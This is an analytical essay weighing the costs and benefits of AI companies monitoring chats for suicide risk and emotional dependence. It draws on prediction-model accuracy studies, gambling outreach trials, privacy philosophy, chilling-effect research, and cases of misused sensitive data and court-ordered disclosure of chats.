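There is still a reasonable case for prediction, because it helps a clinic with too few staff decide where to start. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the riskiest 5% of visits to mental health specialists accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths, although only 5.4% of these patients attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. A stricter threshold gives more reliable flags but misses more people. In *Complex modeling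 with detailed temporal predictors*, which also covered patients of mental health specialists, about 11% of visits flagged at a top 1% threshold were followed by an attempt within 90 days, but these visits accounted for only 18% of all attempts.

These models worked from health records. Conversations may well contain better clues, but someone would have to show that they do. Hanson writes that the Future of Privacy Forum knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings. Until that changes, an AI company can defensibly tell Dana's sister that Dana has talked about suicide, but not how likely Dana is to attempt it.

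### Measuring dependence

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of a system that claims to detect emotional dependence, because there is no agreed way to tell who is dependent. For suicide risk, by contrast, researchers can check a flag against a clinician's reading, a hospital record or a death certificate.

Researchers have too many questionnaires for measuring dependence on AI. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes six, with between 6 and 18 items each. Several draw on tests for addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, includes items on symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. Tran and colleagues object that most of these scales use a single range from mild to severe, so someone who uses an assistant intensively to get more work done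 can receive the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

Tran and colleagues tested a scale that measures dependence on the assistant for tasks separately from dependence on it for company, which is an improvement. But they validated it on 386 people in Spain by comparing the answers with those from other questionnaires, including one on internet addiction and one on trust in the model. Agreement among questionnaires doesn't show that a high scorer has been harmed, and under the scale's own interpretation, dependence can occur without dysfunction.

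A measure of dependence that can't separate distress from enthusiasm would also flag many satisfied users. In Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, self-declared dependence correlated with feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot (0.46) and about as strongly with interest in using chatbots in daily life (0.50).

A company might look at how much people use the assistant instead of giving them questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less with others. However, the researchers randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long they spent, so loneliness may have caused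 the heavier use. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, and the maximum was about 28, which Dana would exceed in one bad night.

A company may be able to predict problematic use better from why people use an assistant than from how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after asking about their motives for using AI. They defined problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. It had a correlation of 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and 0.44 with frequency of use. Age, gender, loneliness and the other personal characteristics they measured explained little, so a company couldn't just monitor a few vulnerable groups.

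There are good reasons to be cautious about the 0.69. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, so some of the overlap comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the scale's midpoint. By contrast, in Fang's experiment, people assigned to personal conversations became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Perhaps being told to discuss your feelings for five minutes is different from going to a chatbot because you have nobody else, but nobody has settled this.

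If Suh and colleagues are right, monitoring has to intrude further on users' privacy. A company can count Dana's sessions without reading her messages, but it has to analyse them to find out whether she has moved from spreadsheets to confiding. Even then, it wouldn't know whether the change is bad for her. Suh and colleagues cite critics who say researchers shouldn't treat intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to the person's life, but a chat log rarely contains evidence of all three.

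### Phone calls to gamblers

A correct alert is useful only if the response to it helps. The clearest evidence that contacting people can help comes from a randomised trial with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports a one-year follow-up of the customers.

The researchers chose participants from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money over the previous year. They formed 1,003 groups of three people matched on sex, age and losses. Within each group, they randomly assigned one person to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact. The average loss in 2016 was 88,197 kroner, roughly $10,000.

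*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), a second analysis of the trial, describes the calls. Staff told customers that they were among those who had lost the most and asked if they had time to talk. They invited customers to guess their losses for the year and offered to tell them the real figure. Then they encouraged customers to reflect on it and explained options such as limits and breaks. The calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter covered the same points.

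The main outcome was theoretical loss (the amount staked multiplied by the house's edge), so that a lucky month wouldn't be mistaken for gambling less. Over 12 months it fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% among people who weren't contacted. Those figures come from the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both got through. Staff reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to phone, so a policy of phoning people would presumably reduce theoretical loss by less than 30%. But when the researchers included everyone assigned to a call or letter, whether or not it got through, both still reduced theoretical loss more than no contact did.

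This is a strong result for a six-minute conversation, and it lasted. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, a later Dutch study, gives the trial's 12-week reductions as 29%, 15% and 3%. The main doubt is whether participants moved their gambling to other operators. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem with early interventions of this kind, and Norsk Tipping's own database couldn't rule it out. More than 93% of the participants were still its customers a year later, which is somewhat reassuring. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish follow-up, calls the approach promising but says there are few studies and the Norwegian findings need to be replicated.

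Norsk Tipping did this with very little inference. It used records it already had to tell customers how much they had lost, and it told nobody else. It didn't try to work out who was addicted or in despair. Some of the customers it called could no doubt afford their losses, and for them the mistake meant a short phone call that they could decline.

### Outreach to veterans

REACH VET is closer to what AI companies are trying to do. The US Veterans Health Administration has used the programme nationally since 2017. Every month an algorithm uses health records to score patients for suicide risk. Staff pass the names of the top 0.1% to clinicians, who review each patient's care and try to get in touch.

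*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. On average the algorithm flagged 6,276 patients a month, of whom three or four died by suicide within 30 days, a positive predictive value of 0.054%. Of the patients who died by suicide, 98% had not been flagged. No algorithm that flagged this many patients could have had a high positive predictive value, because there were only about 180 suicides a month. Even if the list had included everyone who died by suicide, less than 3% of the flags would have been right. For attempts and deaths together, 5.2% of the flags were right.

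The programme seems to do some good anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so the researchers compared changes among flagged patients with changes among patients just below the threshold and among similar groups from before the programme started. Flagged patients completed more appointments, were more likely to get a new safety plan (a written plan for coping with a crisis), and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by 5%. That result is promising but not conclusive, because the groups' earlier trends differed slightly and most of the evaluators worked for the department that runs the programme.

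*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) found no link between the programme and suicide after 6, 12 or 24 months. The 24-month results are compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more, so the programme may still prevent some suicides. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. An AI company will struggle to prove that its alerts prevent suicides if even a national health system can't tell whether its outreach does.

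REACH VET also has advantages that no AI company has. The patient is already in treatment, and the caller is a clinician who has the patient's records and can offer an appointment. Trusted Contact sends a text message to someone such as a sister, who may not know what to do. Without figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't compare what happened to people with and without an alert. The Ash audit measured whether Ash provided crisis resources, not how users fared, so it can't show whether alerts help. In one of its three recorded failures, Ash gave no hotline number, but the user afterwards left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

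### How accurate an alert has to be

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Let *p* be the positive predictive value, *B* the average benefit of acting when the person is at risk, and *C* the average harm of acting when she isn't. Acting does more good than harm if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A mistaken hotline message irritates Dana for a moment. If showing the number to someone who needs it does 100 times as much good as that irritation does harm, the company should show it whenever *p* is above 1%, so a classifier that is right 12% of the time is easily good enough. Alerting her sister by mistake is more serious. If that does a fifth as much harm as a correct alert does good, *p* has to exceed 17%, which the classifier reaches only with human review, when it is right 71% of the time. These ratios are made up, and people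 will disagree about them, but nobody can sensibly choose a threshold without some such ratio in mind. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* uses similar reasoning to model how accurate a prediction must be to justify each of two interventions in American health care.

Sending the police is harder to justify. Officers arriving at three in the morning could frighten Dana, expose her to her neighbours and end with her in hospital against her will, because of a payday loan. If a mistaken visit does as much harm as a correct one does good, more than half the flags have to be right for the visits to help overall. The classifier with 99.9% specificity just meets that threshold, but using it at ChatGPT's scale would still send police to about 800,000 people a week who weren't at risk. That many mistaken visits is a good reason not to use it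 this way, and no company proposes to.

Even when a flag is correct, a visit may not be justified, because *B* is the benefit of this particular response, and a visit may do little for someone who *is* suicidal. It could also do harm, for instance if she never confides in anyone again. If the harm outweighs the good on average, *B* is negative and no level of accuracy can justify the visit. But for someone in immediate danger who can't or won't call for help, a visit might be the only thing that works. The Norwegian trial and REACH VET both tested offers of help that people were free to turn down, so a company that wants to send someone uninvited needs evidence from uninvited visits to know whether they do more good than harm.

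## What does being watched cost the user?

In most protective monitoring, a classifier scores a user's messages and flags nothing alarming, and no person ever reads them. It isn't obvious that the user has lost any privacy in that case, and some careful writers think they haven't.

### Whether a machine can intrude

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known version of this argument in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). He was defending the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had been monitoring Americans' communications outside the usual legal framework. The agency collected so much, he wrote, that computers had to sift it first for names, addresses and phone numbers of interest. He argued that this sifting couldn't invade anyone's privacy because a computer isn't sentient, and that if anything it protected privacy by keeping most of the material away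 from intelligence officers. Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, recalls that Google defended Gmail in much the same way when it began matching adverts to the contents of emails.

A classifier that flags suicidal users leads human reviewers to read conversations they would never have opened otherwise, since they wouldn't have gone looking for these users at all. In the earlier worked example, they open thousands of conversations with people who aren't at risk. Posner is right that machine screening keeps humans from reading most people's chats, but nobody was ever going to read everyone's chats anyway.

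The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018) that you lose privacy only when someone actually gains access to your information. In his example, you leave your diary in a café and come back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells you, truthfully, that she kept it shut. Macnish thinks you lost control of the diary but lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a government that collects emails and never reads them hasn't violated anyone's privacy.

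Macnish doesn't mean this as a defence of the NSA. In another version of the story, the stranger still hasn't opened the diary, but she recognises its owner as a public figure, guesses from his face that it contains something scandalous, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He is arguably worse off than if she had read it all and said nothing. Losing control also creates a risk, since someone else now decides what happens to the secrets and may profit from revealing them. An owner who can't tell whether anyone has looked will sensibly act as if someone has. So even on the account of privacy that suits AI companies best, a log that nobody opens can harm Dana.

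The rival account treats privacy as control. *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr 2019) quotes Alan Westin's classic definition of privacy as the claim to determine "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about you. Julie Inness, whom Macnish answers at length, gives the example of a woman who drags a friend into a closet because someone is trying to overhear them. Inness thinks the eavesdropper has already invaded the woman's privacy by making her hide, while Macnish thinks he has only threatened it. They disagree mostly about whether to call this an invasion, since Macnish also thinks that merely threatening someone's privacy can be wrong.

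Contextual integrity avoids this dispute because its test is whether a flow of information fits the setting, and a flow can fail that test even if the recipient is a program.

The diary comparison doesn't account for inference. An unread diary contains only what its owner wrote, while a classifier adds the conclusion that Dana is probably suicidal. Kerr argues that a machine can reduce someone's privacy without being conscious, if it forms reliable beliefs about her and can act on them in ways that affect her opportunities. He admits that this claim is modest, and he leaves open which of these losses of privacy are wrong. Schneier makes a related point by comparing computers with dogs. People don't mind a dog watching them, because it won't remember the details or tell anyone, but a computer might do both.

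I would draw the line roughly where the score stops being temporary. Posner's argument works well for a helpline banner that appears in Dana's own window, provided the company discards the score afterwards. It works badly for ChatGPT's safety summaries, because a summary can change how ChatGPT treats her weeks later without anyone reading it.

Once a reviewer opens the chat, Posner, Macnish and Inness would all agree that privacy is at stake. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising "is not the most important issue". What the company keeps, and what it does with the result, probably matters more to Dana.

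### What people stop looking up

A chilling effect occurs when people say, search or ask less because they believe someone is watching. It can happen even if no one reads anything.

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. Views dropped suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the analysis, and the longer-term trend turned from growth to decline. Looking up al-Qaeda in an encyclopaedia is legal and usually innocent, so most of the people who stopped reading these articles were presumably doing nothing wrong.

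In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive each term was, including how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government. After news of US government surveillance broke in June 2013, searches for the terms rated likely to cause such trouble fell, though only by a few per cent. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. This second result is more relevant to Dana because it suggests that news of government surveillance can put people off looking up private matters that don't interest the government.

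Both studies measured what people did, which is their great strength. But everyone heard the news at about the same time, so neither study had a randomly chosen comparison group that hadn't heard it. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have increased interest in terrorism just before the revelations and made the later fall look steeper. People who fear that a government will suspect them may also react differently from people who fear that a company will try to help them.

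### What patients stop telling doctors

Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors collect private information to help the patient. In a randomised experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), 562 pupils at three Californian high schools each listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in some recordings, promised it with exceptions in others, and didn't mention it in the rest.

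| What the pupils heard | Willing to disclose sensitive matters | Willing to seek care in future |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of confidentiality | 39% | 53% |
| Either promise | 46.5% | 67% |

The promise with exceptions is the relevant one for AI companies because it resembles an honest notice about monitoring. Of the pupils who heard it, 62% were willing to return to the doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise. The exceptions made pupils less willing to return, but even the qualified promise seems to have worked better than saying nothing about confidentiality. A company that told Dana exactly when it would break her confidence, and promised to keep it otherwise, might lose fewer users than it expects.

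Diane Reddy and colleagues (2002) found a much larger effect when they asked about parents. They surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. Of these girls, 59% said that if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections. Almost all of that 59% said they would keep having sex, so the rule would have greatly reduced their care without much reducing their risk.

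However, both studies measured only intentions. Ford's pupils were reacting to a recording, and Reddy's girls were predicting their response to a rule they had strong reason to oppose. Some who said they would stop coming would surely have continued. The comparison between Ford's groups is still informative, because exaggeration should affect all of them about equally. But the 59% figure is a better indication of how strongly the girls felt than of how many would have stopped.

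In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Other states adopted their own rules at different times, some requiring therapists to warn the potential victim and others only allowing it. Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates within states as the rules changed, and found in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that mandatory warnings increased homicides by about 5%. He suggests this happens because patients stop confiding violent thoughts, or therapists avoid patients who have them, so dangerous people go without treatment.

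If that is right, a rule meant to save lives has led to deaths by making people hide. But there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. States didn't adopt these laws at random, and American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to therapy, such as the crack trade. Edwards also couldn't observe whether anyone had left treatment. The country had around 20,000 homicides a year in this period, so a 5% increase everywhere would have meant about 1,000 more, which is a lot to blame on patients who kept quiet or lost their therapists. The study is a reason to take seriously the possibility that these laws backfire, but it is weak evidence that they do, and it concerns threats to others rather than suicide.

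### Why people confide in chatbots

People often tell chatbots things because no person is listening. One of the 18 people Vecchione and colleagues followed said that the absence of judgment "definitely reduces a barrier for me being candid". Another felt judged by real people even when he knew they weren't judging him. Human review is a particularly awkward safeguard for such users because it brings back a human listener, whose absence made them willing to talk.

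Some users also assume protections that don't exist. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed health privacy rules covered their chats. One of them remembered signing confidentiality documents with therapists and said of ChatGPT, "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit." Thirteen had never read a privacy policy. Courts can order companies to hand over chats, and OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a demand for 20 million of them in a lawsuit.

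Correcting these beliefs might make people more careful. Ten of the 21 already withheld or disguised details. One woman in her sixties or seventies would ask the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman, then discuss her own troubles as if they were the character's. She is doing what Inness's friends did in the closet. The disguise protects her, and people who took such precautions said they confided more as a result. But it would also make monitoring less reliable, because a reviewer who dismissed fiction would miss her if she were in danger, and taking fiction seriously would lead to false alarms to the families of novelists.

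The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and five had concluded that protecting themselves was pointless. Seven acknowledged that sharing might harm them but cared more about feeling better now. Vecchione's participants likewise kept using chatbots despite their worries, often because they had no affordable alternative. So a warning about monitoring wouldn't stop everyone from sharing, and those who kept sharing wouldn't necessarily approve of being monitored. Both studies recruited existing users, so they missed anyone who had already stopped.

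### Whether privacy controls change what people share

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* comes closer to an experiment. Its 354 American participants all used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls, one at a time, and rated how protected they would feel and how the control would change their willingness to talk to a chatbot about anxiety, low mood or a difficult relationship.

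Willingness ratings were highest for the options to delete a conversation, delete the whole account or chat anonymously. The researchers compared the other options with deleting a conversation. The odds of a higher rating were 0.31 times as large for an option to stop the company training its models on the chats, and 0.25 times as large for running the model on the user's own device. Both controls appealed to people less than deletion did, but the ratios don't show that either put people off compared with having no control. Many participants didn't understand what running the model locally meant, and one thought it would let her continue the conversation on another device.

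The training option scored lowest of all for perceived protection, apparently because it alerted people to a use of their chats they hadn't considered. "I fear my personal words will be used with other AI sessions," one participant wrote. A notice explaining when reviewers may read a chat could have the same effect, even if its wording is reassuring. About one participant in six thought that no control would really protect them, and some doubted that deleting a chat would also delete what the company had inferred from it.

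All of these answers concern an imaginary chatbot. The participants weren't in distress when they answered, and nobody checked what they went on to share. Earlier work cited in the study found that giving people more control over their data led them to disclose more, sometimes to their detriment, so a popular control may change behaviour without making anyone safer.

None of this directly tests the effect of telling users they are monitored. In a proper test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen group of users that the company checks chats for signs of suicide risk and may contact someone, tell other users nothing new, and compare what the two groups write afterward. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a widely used assistant.

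OpenAI may have missed a chance to learn whether monitoring changes what users say. In August 2025 it disclosed, in the middle of a long blog post, that it scans chats for plans to harm others, has people review them and may involve the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger that followed. Comparing conversations about suicide before and after the post would have resembled Penney's study, but OpenAI's published estimates begin in October, so outsiders have no earlier figure. ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users that November, so the news evidently didn't drive most people away, but the number of users doesn't show what, if anything, they stopped saying.

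### Whether saving lives settles it

The obvious reply is that most people would accept some monitoring if it saved lives, and that reply has some force. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (August 2026) describes a man who typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's system detected them, the company told the FBI, and police arrested him. Few people would want OpenAI to have ignored those messages. The legal scholar William Simon also points out in *Boston Review* that almost everyone who thinks about it accepts that the pressure of being watched can do good.

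But the Florida case involved a threat to someone else, so it doesn't show that alerts prevent suicides. If they don't, people who agreed to monitoring because it saves lives aren't getting the benefit they agreed to it for. And when people stop writing about something because they're being watched, the system can't flag it, so monitoring could save fewer lives.

A modest chilling effect could cancel out the benefit of a weak intervention, as a rough calculation with invented values shows. In the earlier example with human review, the company sent correct alerts for 81% of the users at risk. Suppose that announcing the system makes some of those users go silent, and that each of them loses whatever good the conversation was doing. If an alert helps a person as much as silence hurts them, 45% would have to go silent before monitoring did more harm than good. If an alert helps only a tenth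 as much, 7.5% would be enough. For comparison, the exceptions in Ford's experiment led to a drop of ten percentage points. The calculation leaves out people who turn from the chatbot to a friend, which might be better for them.

It also matters whose agreement counts, because a majority in favour of monitoring may consist largely of people who never expect to be flagged. Macnish borrows three questions about risk from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff: who is harmed if it goes badly, who benefits if it goes well, and who decides. When the government makes motorcyclists wear helmets, the riders bear the burden and get the benefit, though someone else decides. When monitoring wrongly flags a user, she bears the harm, someone else benefits and the company decides, though supporters of protective monitoring tend to picture it as similar to the helmet law. The company may benefit as well, since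 Vecchione and colleagues argue that crisis detection partly serves to limit its legal and reputational risk.

People who write about dark subjects, including novelists, probably attract many of the mistaken flags. Some people in treatment live with suicidal thoughts for years without intending to act on them, and therapy encourages them to talk about it. A classifier usually lacks the history that their therapists know. Treatment is also common, as 61% of participants in the survey on privacy controls had received mental health care and 19% were receiving it at the time. Trauma survivors may describe a past suicide attempt or assault so vividly that it sounds current.

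Some users fear that a relative will read what they write. Participants in the same survey worried about a "snoopy spouse" and about family members who knew their phone passwords, and one mentioned victims of domestic violence who need to find help and delete the evidence before a partner searches the phone. Alerting a contact the user freely chose avoids much of this danger, but alerting a parent may not.

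Others fear the police. One participant wrote that being too honest about your struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house". OpenAI said in 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, but someone who has seen only a headline about ChatGPT and law enforcement has no reason to know that. People who have had bad experiences with the police, or who could be deported after a visit, have more to lose if they wrongly assume that no one will report them. If they respond by hiding how bad they feel, the company will count them as users who were never at risk.

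## How does data gathered for protection come to be misused?

Data that shows someone is vulnerable often also shows that a company could profit from her. A protective system might respond to Dana's questions about four credit cards by suggesting a debt charity, while a payday lender would see someone likely to accept a loan. A gambler who can't stop is worth a lot to a bookmaker until his money runs out. Someone who opens an assistant at three every morning counts as a success by the measures software companies normally use.

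Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one for which a company collected it. It can be harmless or even good, as when researchers spot a dangerous drug in old prescription records. Protective monitoring makes secondary use riskier because the company stores judgements about people's weak points. There is no public evidence that an AI company has sold its crisis or dependence flags or used them to target adverts. The documented misuse comes from companies in related businesses, though courts and police have obtained many ordinary chats.

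### A high-value customer

In April 2017 an English gambler, anonymised in court as RTM, activated an account with Sky Betting and Gaming. He lost £46,000, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025), and received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018. The records produced when he later requested his data and then sued filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company held and continuously updated around 500 behavioural data points on each customer it tracked.

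The marketing team's models classified RTM as "high-value" and, when he stopped gambling, as someone to "win back". The company had safeguards meant to stop marketing to people at high risk, but it had set their financial triggers so high that a man on his income could never reach them, even by spending everything he had. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

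In *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, Christl (2022) found signs of vulnerability and addictive behaviour in the customer profiles that Sky Betting and its data suppliers built. One customer's record included a "win-back" value of £1,190, an estimate of what they would lose after returning.

In RTM's case, one company set both the commercial and the protective thresholds, and it made the commercial one sensitive and the protective one nearly useless. The safeguards never flagged him, so the company had no protective flag to misuse. An AI company that wants both to detect dependence and to increase daily use would be tempted to do the same. Even when a company has correctly recorded who needs protection, it may still market to them. In 2023 Britain's Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power £490,000 after it sent a promotion to customers who had signed up to exclude themselves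 from gambling.

RTM won in the High Court in January 2025 because Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that his consent had no legal effect. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner, and the company's records showed him ticking boxes to confirm that he had read a privacy notice, though he said he hadn't read it. The judge asked whether he had really understood and wanted what he agreed to or, if not, whether he had freely chosen not to find out. She thought his gambling had impaired his decisions too much for either, although she accepted that he wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it.

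The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), holding that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer took a clear action indicating agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it doesn't have to show what the customer was thinking. In the lead judgment, Warby (2026) objected that people with legal capacity make unwise and irrational decisions all the time, and the law normally holds them to those decisions. He also couldn't see how a business would know when a customer's consent had fallen below the required quality.

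RTM's other complaints, including that the company used his data unfairly, are still undecided. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that he received partial permission to appeal on 28 September 2026.

For now, an AI company in England could probably rely on a dependent user's click as consent, just as it could on anyone else's. But a record that the user is dependent might limit what the company does next. Warby suggested that using someone's data could be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised their ability to choose. Sky Betting's barrister had also conceded that a gambling firm can't use its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know about the problem. So a record that Dana is dependent could make it harder for a company to defend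 selling her things. That risk could also give the company a reason never to check whether she is dependent, which complicates the case for critics who would prefer it not to know.

Data can leak to advertisers without anyone building a profile like RTM's. In February 2025 the Observer tested 150 gambling sites and found that 52 sent data about visitors to Meta without their explicit consent. The sites used the Meta Pixel, code that reports which pages visitors open and which buttons they click. The Observer's reporter, who hadn't agreed to this, soon saw gambling adverts on Facebook. *Penny for Your Prompts* showed that some chat sites run similar trackers. A tracker on a page that displays a crisis banner might therefore reveal that a user has been flagged without the company meaning to share it, though nobody seems to have documented a case.

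### Helplines and therapy

Gambling firms make money from gambling, so their customers may expect some of this. People have more reason to trust a crisis line.

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer people in distress by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit customer service software company it had helped create. The charity removed names and other identifying details from the data. It owned part of Loris and hoped the business would help fund its free service. It disclosed data sharing to texters in terms of service about 50 paragraphs long, which hardly anyone in a crisis would read.

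Within days of the report, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher and board member who had voted for it, wrote publicly that she had been wrong.

Anonymisation addressed the worry that someone might recognise a texter, but many critics objected to the purpose. People had written those messages to stay alive, and a company was using them to learn how to calm annoyed customers. No texter is known to have been harmed as a result, and someone who cares only about consequences could reasonably defend the deal.

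Chats that an AI company has flagged for suicide risk or dependence would be useful for training models. The company could use them to make replies safer, which is close to the original purpose, or to learn what keeps lonely people talking. The second use is a concern that has not been established, but users would be unable to tell which use the company was making of their chats.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of giving health information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of more than seven million visitors and users to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over four million of them to accounts. BetterHelp could then advertise to those people and to others who resembled them.

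Simply being on the list it sent to Facebook was revealing, even without anything from a therapy session. A list of users whom an AI company has flagged for suicide risk would be revealing in the same way, so removing the transcripts wouldn't make it safe to share.

According to the FTC, BetterHelp had left most decisions about Facebook advertising to a junior analyst, a recent graduate with little training in protecting health data. In July 2023 the FTC finalised an order that made BetterHelp pay $7.8 million, banned it from sharing health data for advertising, and required it to ask recipients to delete the data it had shared. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing and said its practices were standard in the industry.

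### Adverts in assistants

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised not to sell conversations to advertisers, let adverts influence answers, or show adverts near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

To keep an advert away from a chat about despair, though, the advertising system has to classify the chat as being about despair. A company can and should discard that label immediately, but it can't keep its promise without making the inference. OpenAI's announcement also didn't list debt among its examples of sensitive subjects, so the promise may not cover Dana's questions about her credit cards.

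Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose adverts and posts on its other services in most countries, though it says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of adverts, partly because people tell Claude such personal things, and that the company would explain why if it changed this policy.

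These are promises about current policy, and companies often revise their policies. A flag stored under one policy may still exist when the next takes effect. In May, about three months after the test began, OpenAI rewrote the part of its privacy policy on advertisers' data (ConductAtlas, 2026).

### Courts and prosecutors

A company that keeps all its promises can still have to hand data over. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and its lawyers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced the paper's articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. It exempted some business customers.

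The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers and experts could use the logs only for the case. The judges considered these protections adequate, and they probably prevent most of the obvious harms, but removing names protects people less when a conversation describes their lives. Dana's sister, for example, might recognise her from the payday loan and the spreadsheets.

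None of these users was involved in the lawsuit. The orders show that a judge can override a company's deletion schedule if the data might matter to a case. A court could also require that ChatGPT's safety summaries be kept longer.

Prosecutors ask for particular people's chats. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier, and his question to it about whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that legal privilege didn't protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case. People who confide in an assistant as they would in a lawyer or therapist may not get the same legal protection.

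Government requests to OpenAI are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are rising quickly, based on totals in OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Other account data | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests.

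There seems to be no reported case in which a court made an AI company hand over its suicide or dependence flags, but one is easy to imagine. In a custody dispute, for example, a father's lawyer might ask whether ChatGPT ever flagged the mother. A flag could do more damage than the chat because it looks like an expert finding, even though most flags may be wrong. The mother would then have to explain away a judgement she didn't know had been made about her.

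### Tumbler Ridge

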